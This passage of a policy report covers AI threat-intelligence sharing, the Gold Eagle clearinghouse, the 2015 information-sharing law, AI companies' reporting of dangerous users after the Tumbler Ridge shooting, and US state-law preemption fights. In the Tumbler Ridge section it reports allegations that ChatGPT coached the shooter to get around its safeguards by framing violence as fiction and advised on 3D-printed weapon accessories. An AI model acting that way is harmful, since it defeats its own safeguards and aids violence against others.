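2. Gold Eagle checks that each flaw is real and removes duplicates.
3. It informs the software's maker through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used.
4. It tells the operators of important systems which flaws to repair first and helps to distribute the patches.

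Gold Eagle cannot force private companies to fix security flaws. CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies, and in June it set deadlines as short as three days for fixing their most dangerous flaws, but its orders do not bind hospitals or banks. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that officials had not explained who would run the clearinghouse day to day or how they would protect sensitive data. Anthropic was expected to take part and had promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence.

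By September the arrangements were somewhat clearer. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), describes them as jointly managed by the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon. Companies still report ordinary vulnerabilities directly through VINCE and active attacks through other channels.

Evidence of Gold Eagle's results is hard to find. The launch announcement promised patching at a speed and scale "never seen before" but didn't state how many flaws had been received or repaired. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because people to make the repairs are increasingly scarce.

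A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to an attacker. On 1 December, bank regulators had to defend their cyber practices to a House committee after a breach of a Treasury system (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). The breach has no reported link to Gold Eagle, but companies have reason to ask how the department will protect what they submit.

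### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A company that tells the government about an attack takes legal risks. Customers might sue it, competitors might obtain the information, and a regulator might use it as evidence. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce these risks. The law is often called "CISA 2015", which invites confusion with the agency. It protects companies that follow its rules in four ways:

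- **Liability.** The Act shields companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems for threats and sharing what they find.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors can exchange threat information without breaking competition law.
- **Disclosure.** Nobody can obtain the shared information through federal or state freedom-of-information laws, and a company keeps its legal privilege over what it shares.
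- **Regulation.** The Act restricts regulators' use of the information against the company, a protection that Mayer Brown (2025) lists among those that end when the law expires.

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years and has not agreed on a long-term renewal. The Act has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The extension that ended the second lapse applied retroactively to September 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Another temporary extension keeps the Act in force until 11 December 2026.

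The obstacle is a dispute about government pressure on social-media companies. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, wants any long renewal to bar officials from pressing these companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed a ten-year extension without that condition. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups have asked Congress to extend the Act through 2035 in the annual defence bill.

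Even a renewed Act might not cover everything that AI developers want to share. It was written before generative AI and does not mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what is needed but wants Congress to add distillation. The address of a server that attacks a bank clearly fits the Act, but a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon fits much less well because it threatens no computer network. The Wiley lawyers advise companies to check whether the Act fully covers what they do through Gold Eagle and, if not, to look for protection in the terms of participation.

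### What companies keep back

All these channels depend on what companies choose to report. A developer gains credit for exposing foreign spies but may prefer not to disclose an attack that its safeguards should have stopped. Officials have few ways to check, which national-security practitioners identified as a weakness when surveyed for Geller (2026), *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say*. Published threat reports are therefore good evidence that particular operations took place, but not of how common such operations are.

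Congress could make reporting compulsory, as it has for attacks on critical infrastructure. A 2022 law requires operators to report serious incidents and ransom payments to CISA, but the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which has been under White House review since October 2026. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that governments need reports of serious incidents, but warns that companies will share less about near misses and early warning signs if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would be subject to such duties, but the concern is reasonable. Lawmakers could address it by requiring reports of defined incidents and protecting information that companies volunteer about anything else.

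American banks have shared threat intelligence for much longer than AI developers. They have exchanged warnings through their own centre, FS-ISAC, since 1999, despite competing for customers. A bank loses little by telling a rival which address is attacking it, and it may get the next warning in return. AI developers can share addresses and account patterns on the same terms. Sharing a jailbreak is riskier because it may reveal how a company's safeguards work, which is a reason for the Forum's limits on use.

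Banks are also among the industries asking Congress to renew the 2015 Act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They appear to worry more about their supervisors than about one another. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank submitting its vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury houses both this clearinghouse and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. AI developers face a similar problem when the officials who receive their reports can also delay their products.

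The two lapses of the 2015 Act offer a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Daniel saw little change in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That possible effect matters for AI because many of its sharing arrangements are new. The industry groups say the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty, though they would benefit from the protection even if it didn't make them share more. The lapses were short and companies could expect Congress to renew the law, so a permanent expiry might do more damage.

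### Secrets that governments cannot pass on

Governments often share information late or leave out the useful parts. An agency that warns a developer about a particular hacking group risks revealing that it has been reading the group's messages. Few employees at an AI company have the security clearance to hear the details, and those who do may not be allowed to tell the engineers who could act on them.

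The 2015 Act deals with part of this problem by requiring agencies to have procedures for sharing both classified and unclassified information. Automated Indicator Sharing can distribute an indicator that came from a secret operation as long as the indicator itself is not secret, so a company can block a hostile address without knowing how the government found it. This works less well for a developer deciding whether a customer with ordinary-looking questions belongs to a foreign weapons programme. The customer's address may be unremarkable, and the developer needs the secret part of the intelligence. The NSA's guidance on encryption shows that an agency can respond quickly in public when it can recommend a fix without describing an enemy.

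### Attackers who move to open models

An attacker banned by one AI company may switch to another company's model. In 2025, Google and Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran the commands it got back. These requests went through a hosting company, which could have blocked them. But a group could also download the model and run it on its own computers, and then no company would have an account to ban or activity to report.

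Bans still slow attackers down, and they force capable groups to use weaker models for as long as the best ones stay closed. The open model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed models in the British and American tests. If open models catch up, sharing details of attackers' accounts and prompts will become less useful, but sharing software vulnerabilities and hostile addresses will still help, because a patch or a blocked connection protects the victim whichever model the attacker uses.

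## Reporting suspicious accounts to the authorities

Under American law, AI companies can mostly decide for themselves whether to report a customer who seems to be planning to hurt someone. Such a report has to name the customer, so it goes to the police rather than through the threat-intelligence channels. In 2025 OpenAI decided not to report a Canadian user who killed eight people the following February. Canada's parliament is now considering a bill that would make companies disclose how they reach these decisions.

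### How companies find and refer an account

No company can have people read every conversation, so detection starts with classifiers, programs that score messages for signs of forbidden use. Employees then examine the accounts that look worst. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says it looks for patterns in hostile users' behaviour rather than at isolated exchanges. A crime novelist might ask a single question about poison, but is unlikely to send weeks of messages about poisoning a particular neighbour.

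The reviewers decide whether the user has broken the company's rules, which can lead to a ban, and whether to tell the police. Companies set a higher threshold for reporting than for banning because a mistaken report can do more harm, such as bringing armed officers to an innocent person's door. In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). Two months later, the company said that it was respecting users' privacy by not referring people to the police if they seemed likely to harm only themselves.

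Other developers' rules are at least as general. Google's policy on government requests covers all its services and allows disclosure when the company reasonably believes this can prevent death or serious physical harm. In June 2026, during its dispute with the Commerce Department, Anthropic promised to report malicious activity.

If a company bans a dangerous user without reporting them to the authorities, that person loses access to the model, but the company can no longer see what they write.

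### What American law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer communication or data-processing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages, unless an exception applies. It also restricts what they can tell American agencies about customers' accounts. The emergency exception allows, but does not require, a company to disclose this information to an agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This wording may help explain why OpenAI looked for an imminent risk, since a danger months away may not qualify.

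Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computers in mind. It is unclear how well the Act fits a chatbot, because the company's own machine is the other party to the conversation. The emergency exception covers only American agencies, so a company that wants to send a user's chats to the Canadian police may have to go through the FBI or rely on another exception, such as the user's consent.

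Officials can compel a company to hand over data it hasn't volunteered. The more private the data, the more justification they have to show.

| Instrument | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency | Name, address, payment details and login times |
| Court order | A judge, on specific facts that show relevance | Other account records |
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | The conversations themselves |
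| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Name, address, length of service and some billing records, often under a secrecy order |

Governments are using these powers on AI companies much more often. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and two editions of its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

| Period | Requests for account records | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
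|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, though it is still tiny for a service of ChatGPT's size. OpenAI disclosed data in only one of the ten emergency cases in late 2025. The table covers only demands from governments, so it excludes cases where OpenAI approaches the police itself.

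Child sexual abuse material is the main exception to companies' discretion over reporting. A provider that learns of such material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews the reports and sends them to the police. A large provider that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. The number of offenders is lower, because the company may file several reports about the same user, according to its *Report on Child Safety Reporting*.

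The law requires companies to report what they find, but not to search for it. Congress had a constitutional reason not to require searches. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches but leaves private companies free to inspect their own systems. If the government makes a company search, however, the courts may treat the company as the government's agent. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 1989 about drug tests that federal rules required or encouraged railways to carry out. A law ordering AI companies to scan every chat for violent plans could therefore amount to a mass search without warrants, and judges might exclude the evidence from trials.

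Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a police officer opened images without a warrant after Google's software had matched them to known abuse material. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled that this violated the Fourth Amendment because no Google employee had looked at the images first. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. Under the reasoning in *Wilson*, police might need a warrant to read a chat that a classifier had flagged but no employee had read.

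### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI, summarises press reports that roughly a dozen employees looked at the case and some wanted to contact the Canadian police. British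 Columbia has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the safety team recommended a referral and that the leadership, including Sam Altman, overruled the team.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as the force acknowledged in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). After the police named the shooter, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

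Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and threatened to legislate if the company did not change its practices quickly, The Logic reported. Two days later, O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before. Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not mentioned a target, a method or a time, and mental-health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under these rules. Global News asked exactly when the new rules had taken effect and got no answer.

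The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. In March the AI minister also asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

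It is hard to know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the home several times over her mental health, most recently that spring. They had also seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. A relative said the police returned them about a month before the shooting. A warning from OpenAI might have given the police a reason to keep them. But the RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main gun used at the school, while a court filing that surfaced in November claims it had returned a gun later used in the attack.

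American prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that he and the attacker discussed the preparations in private messages on Discord, a chat service, from November 2025. If so, most of the known planning took place months after the ban and on another company's service. OpenAI's reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent in June. The greater fault was probably the threshold for reporting, because someone can be dangerous for months before settling on a date.

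Later reports have shifted attention to what ChatGPT told her. In September, *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*). The magazine did not describe its sources. A November report alleged that ChatGPT had also given advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If these accounts are accurate, better safeguards might have mattered as much as a call to the police.

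### Canada's bill

The government introduced the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. It covers large chatbots as well as social media and would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce its rules. Four of its provisions bear on dangerous users:

- The Commission must publish guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP. They would apply where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.
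- Each chatbot company must publish a safety plan describing its criteria for going to the police, "if any", and the number of times it has done so.
- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.
- Companies do not have to search their services for harmful content.

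The bill therefore does not create a duty to report. A company with no criteria for reporting could say so in its plan, though few would want to. The guidelines would still set a much lower threshold than OpenAI's in 2025, because they require only a suspicion of a risk and do not require the risk to be imminent. They would probably have covered the Tumbler Ridge account.

The bill would not have covered the alleged planning on Discord, because it exempts private messages between users. It also limits its definition of a chatbot to services that the public can reach through a website or app and that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. A company's programming tool might fall outside that definition.

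British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*). The bill is not yet law. In early December, the committee examining it had one day of testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). A separate "lawful access" bill is further along, and a Senate committee amended it in November to strengthen its privacy safeguards (Bronskill, 2026, *Senate committee makes amendments to Liberal government's 'lawful access' bill*).

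### Why most automated flags are wrong

People who plan serious violence are so rare that even an excellent detector mostly flags the innocent. Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and that 120 of them are planning serious violence. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of everyone else. (All the rates in this example are invented.) It then produces

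120 × 0.9 = 108 correct flags

1.2 billion ÷ 100,000 = 12,000 false flags

Only 108 of the 12,108 flags, or 0.9 per cent, are correct. If the company sent them all to the police, officers would investigate more than a hundred innocent people for every real planner. The classifier is still more accurate than this may suggest. If each user sends 1,000 messages a year and the classifier scores every message separately, it must be wrong about no more than one message in 100 million to produce this few false flags.

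Human review makes a reported account much more likely to belong to a real planner, but how much more depends on how strict the reviewers are. The table compares lenient reviewers, who report 90 per cent of the real planners and 2 per cent of the false flags, with strict ones, who report 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

| Stage | Real planners reported | Innocent people reported | Share of reports that are right | Planners missed, of 120 |
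|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 108 | 12,000 | 0.9% | 12 |
| With lenient review | 97 | 240 | 29% | 23 |
| With strict review | 54 | 12 | 82% | 66 |

The strict reviewers rarely report an innocent person, but they miss more than half of the people planning attacks. OpenAI's earlier requirement that planning be imminent and credible probably had the same effect, and its looser criteria move it towards the middle row. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a mistaken police visit does compared with a missed attack. Most people would accept four or five mistaken visits to find one would-be killer, provided the police handled the visits well.

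Cost is a weak excuse for skipping the review. At half an hour per flag, reviewing 12,108 flags would take about 6,000 hours, or a year's work for three or four people. A real company would need more reviewers, because its classifiers are surely worse than this one and it also has to look for fraud, hacking and other misuse.

### What banks' reports suggest

American banks have had a duty to report suspected crime for decades. They must file a suspicious activity report, usually within 30 days, when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. The law protects them from lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to tell the customer. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023.

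Few of the reports lead to visible action. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and favours lighter rules, the participating banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports. Law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 per cent. A report that prompts no immediate follow-up can still help an investigator who searches the database years later. But the low follow-up rate suggests that many reports are defensive, since regulators can fine banks for failing to report and an unnecessary report does them little harm.

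In a 2011 model, the economist Előd Takáts compared excessive reporting to crying wolf. As fines for failing to report rise, banks report more transactions that they don't suspect, until the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter. Beyond some point, higher fines give the government less useful information.

AI companies would probably over-report for the same reason, with worse consequences for the people reported. Most customers never learn that their bank has reported them, and the report usually goes into a database. But police need to respond quickly to a report of planned violence, often at the person's home. OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

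### Checking customers' identity

Banks must also check who their customers are. Most AI companies ask for little more than an email address or telephone number, which makes it easy for a banned user to return, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. Identity checks would also make it harder to run operations that depend on thousands of fake accounts, such as the distillation campaigns against Claude.

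The American government has tried to introduce such checks for cloud computing. In January 2021 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Three years later the department proposed a rule that would also have made cloud companies report foreigners who trained large AI models with abilities useful for hacking, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

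Identity checks suit cloud companies better than chatbot companies. Few cloud customers can train a frontier model, and those few already sign large contracts. A chatbot may have a billion users, many of whom ask about illnesses, debts or marriages and would rather stay anonymous. A chatbot company that checked them all would also have to protect a huge store of passports and face scans. A sensible compromise is to check only customers who want riskier abilities or heavy use. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some API customers for official identification before they could use its most advanced models.

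### Should companies have a duty to report?

A legal duty to report would take the decision away from executives who also have publicity and lawsuits to consider. It would also set one threshold for every developer, so that a dangerous person would not go unreported because of which chatbot they used. The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants "clear, enforceable expectations" on identifying and reporting credible threats. Psychotherapists in many American states already have a comparable duty. In the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

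Such a duty may not achieve much if lawmakers draft it cautiously. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that a legal threshold would probably be similar to the one OpenAI already had. A similar threshold would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. A much lower one would flood the police with reports about people with dark thoughts or violent stories.

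The privacy case against a duty to report is partly about safety. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts that they would not confess to a relative, and doing so may help some of them calm down or accept help. If they expect the company to call the police, they may say nothing or move to an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody can see the warning signs. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that mandatory duties for therapists to warn had raised homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because patients became less candid or therapists avoided dangerous ones. This is a single study of a different relationship, so it only suggests that a duty on AI companies could have a similar effect.

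An opinion article about the bill in the Epoch Times argues that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue will push companies to monitor more chats and pass more of them to the police. The bill does not require companies to report chats, which weakens the argument, but the history of bank reports shows that this incentive exists. Geist would rather require companies to be open about their policies than to call the police.

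The best rule is probably a narrow duty to report combined with this kind of openness. A company would have to report a user once its reviewers had concluded that the person probably intended to kill or seriously injure someone, even if no attack seemed imminent. The law would protect companies that made honest mistakes, whether by reporting or by failing to report, which would reduce defensive reporting. In the United States, Congress would have to make clear that the Stored Communications Act permits reports of less immediate dangers.

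A company could still escape this duty by reviewing fewer accounts, and American lawmakers could not easily order it to search because of the Fourth Amendment. Publishing more figures would help. Bill C-34 already requires companies to publish how many times they notify the police, and the government could require them by regulation to publish how many accounts reviewers considered but decided not to report.

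## Permissive regulation: what governments gain and lose by holding back

Canada's bill would give chatbot companies duties that the American federal government has so far chosen not to impose. Holding back can itself give a government influence over companies. It can offer lighter rules to encourage them to invest, release products quickly or cooperate, and threaten stricter rules if they don't. The offer works best when the government can attach conditions and later withdraw it.

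| Concession | What the company receives | What the state asks in return |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | Freedom to release products without approval or reports | Nothing enforceable |
| Preemption (a national law that overrides state laws) | One set of rules instead of up to 50 | Sometimes national duties, such as disclosing catastrophic risks |
| Delay | Time without compliance costs | Readiness by the later date |
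| Sandbox (a supervised trial under relaxed rules) | Early access to a market | Data, supervision and a time limit |
| Liability shield | Fewer or smaller lawsuits | Sometimes disclosure or insurance |
| Faster permits | Earlier data centres and power supplies | A minimum size or investment |
| Export promotion | Loans, guarantees and diplomatic help | Complete packages of American technology and compliance with export controls |

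### Concessions with conditions

Utah runs a sandbox for AI. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic, a health company, use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, provided that doctors checked the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The company gets customers, and the state learns how the product performs before deciding whether to change the law. The EU's AI Act also requires member states to set up sandboxes. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith are exempt from fines under the Act but remain liable to anyone they harm.

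Regulatory sandboxes suit products whose mistakes a regulator can contain. Utah could stop its sandbox trial after a few hundred prescriptions, but a frontier model that helps hackers may do its damage soon after release.

A liability shield can also carry conditions. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear operators owe after an accident, but requires them to buy insurance and contribute to a common fund for victims. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE bill would protect AI developers that publish technical details from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 would shield developers from lawsuits and override state law on their liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). A shield without conditions weakens a company's financial reason to prevent harm without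 guaranteeing the public anything in exchange.

Permits matter because data centres need a lot of land and electricity. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal reviews of data centres that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of demand. The Environmental Protection Agency later set up a group to advise companies on permits, according to Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. But many of the decisions are local, and the March framework would let states keep their zoning laws, as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports.

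Companies must meet the most conditions under the export programme. Under the White House's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), groups of companies propose packages that include chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. They must name the countries they want to sell to, say who will own the data centres, and comply with export controls. The Commerce Department consults other departments and chooses the winners, who get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political-risk insurance. A company that relies on this support has more to lose by refusing an official's request, especially because the Commerce Department also issues export licences.

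### The order against state AI laws

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing rules that hinder AI and steering federal money away from states with burdensome ones. Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with an order that the Federal Register (2025) published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It attacks state laws in four ways:

- The attorney general must create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
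- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, deny those states part of their broadband money. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers.
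- White House advisers must draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft must leave alone state laws on child safety, most matters concerning data centres, and states' own use of AI.

The order cannot repeal a state law. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. When Congress deregulated airlines, by contrast, it barred the states from regulating prices, routes and services, as the law firm Baker Botts points out. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling is also an obstacle to the task force's argument about interstate commerce. The Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork, even though most of the farmers affected were in other states.

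Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and the like. Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The court paused the law at all sides' request, and Colorado replaced it in May.

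Colorado's new law drops the requirement for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It also limits developers' liability to uses that they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* notes that, for the law's first three years, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation before taking enforcement action. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but LawFuel reports that the pause on enforcement also covers it.

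Federal pressure explains only part of this retreat. After about six months of consultation, a working group appointed by the governor published the draft framework on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued (LexBlog). The governor had also supported a federal ban on state AI rules, according to the privacy group EPIC. The lawsuit probably hurried the legislature more than it shaped the new law.

xAI has done worse where states resisted. A judge refused to suspend California's law on disclosing training data, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In September another judge declined to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that the judge relied mainly on the company's three-month delay in suing and did not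 discuss whether its free-speech argument was likely to succeed. xAI appealed that decision as well.

The administration has been slow to spell out its threat to withhold money. About $22.5 billion of broadband funding was left over after states planned their networks, and in September 2026 it was still unclear how the Commerce Department would apply the AI condition (Stateside, *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*). A bipartisan group of senators was pressing the department to say how states could spend the money (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). In November, California accepted $1.4 billion but wrote to the department that the grant terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight (Neenan 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*), so the dispute may go to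 court.

States have kept legislating. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that lawmakers had moved from sweeping bills to narrower ones, such as those on children's use of chatbots and employers' use of AI. The White House has also pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah directly (MultiState, *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*, 2026). By October, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

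### Preemption in Congress

Congress could settle the matter but has repeatedly failed to. In 2025, Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI rules into a budget bill. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, objected that every participating state would give up its power to regulate AI in return for a share of $500 million in new broadband money, equal to 1.2 per cent of the existing programme (Cantwell, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*). The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. House Republicans then failed to get it into the annual defence bill.

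The 2026 drafts offered more federal regulation in exchange for limits on state law. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that the draft would remove state protections without an adequate federal replacement (Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, 2026). A Senate draft in September added a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

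Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption needs votes from both parties. The size of the offers since 2025 supports this. States' powers are the main thing supporters of federal safety rules can trade, so if Congress overrode state laws without adopting such rules in return, the rules would be harder to pass later. But a dispute over preemption could also block a safety law that most members of Congress would otherwise accept, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) warns.

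### Election spending

Some AI investors and executives have spent heavily to get lighter rules. Their largest political network, Leading the Future, wants to block state AI laws and defeat the politicians who promote them (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). The head of its advocacy arm says that existing laws on fraud and product liability are enough, and supports preempting state laws even without new federal protections (BusinessGhana, *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*). A rival network, Public First, favours regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic.

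The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), gives the best totals. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises them:

| Spending in the 2026 elections | Amount |
|---|---|
| Both networks, in primaries | $50.7 million |
| Of which for or against one candidate, Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
| Leading the Future, in the general election to 26 October | $7.4 million |
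| Cash Leading the Future still held | $34 million |

These figures cover congressional races and leave out Meta's separate groups, which concentrate on state elections. Direct lobbying costs far less. OpenAI, for example, reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024.

Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill, lost his primary in June. Other politicians may take that as a warning, although Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI. The AI super PAC networks avoided most close races in the autumn, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), most of the Republicans they backed in November lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it opposed that campaign,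 and candidates lose for many reasons.

### Delay in Europe and Britain

The EU has postponed part of its AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would delay the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Frontier developers gained little from the delay, because their main duties under the Act, which cover general-purpose models, had applied since August 2025.

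Britain has held back further. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but a year later ministers put the bill off in favour of a broader one. Existing regulators still oversee AI in their own industries. Ministers avoided a quarrel with American companies, but they also left the AI Security Institute dependent on those companies to grant access to their models voluntarily.

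### Do lighter rules attract investment?

The December order credits the administration's deregulation with "trillions of dollars of investments", but doesn't estimate what companies would have invested otherwise. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. Biden's AI order was in force throughout that year, and Britain had no general AI law. The United States therefore had an investment boom under moderate rules, while Britain's lighter rules were not enough to attract similar sums. Capital, chips, electricity and skilled people probably matter more.

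Research on the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, shows that strict digital rules can reduce investment and the supply of new products. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman estimated in 2018 that the law had cut the number of venture-capital deals for European technology firms by about 18 per cent compared with American ones. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that it had driven about a third of apps from Google's store and halved the number of new apps entering it. These studies concern privacy law rather than AI, and mostly small firms.

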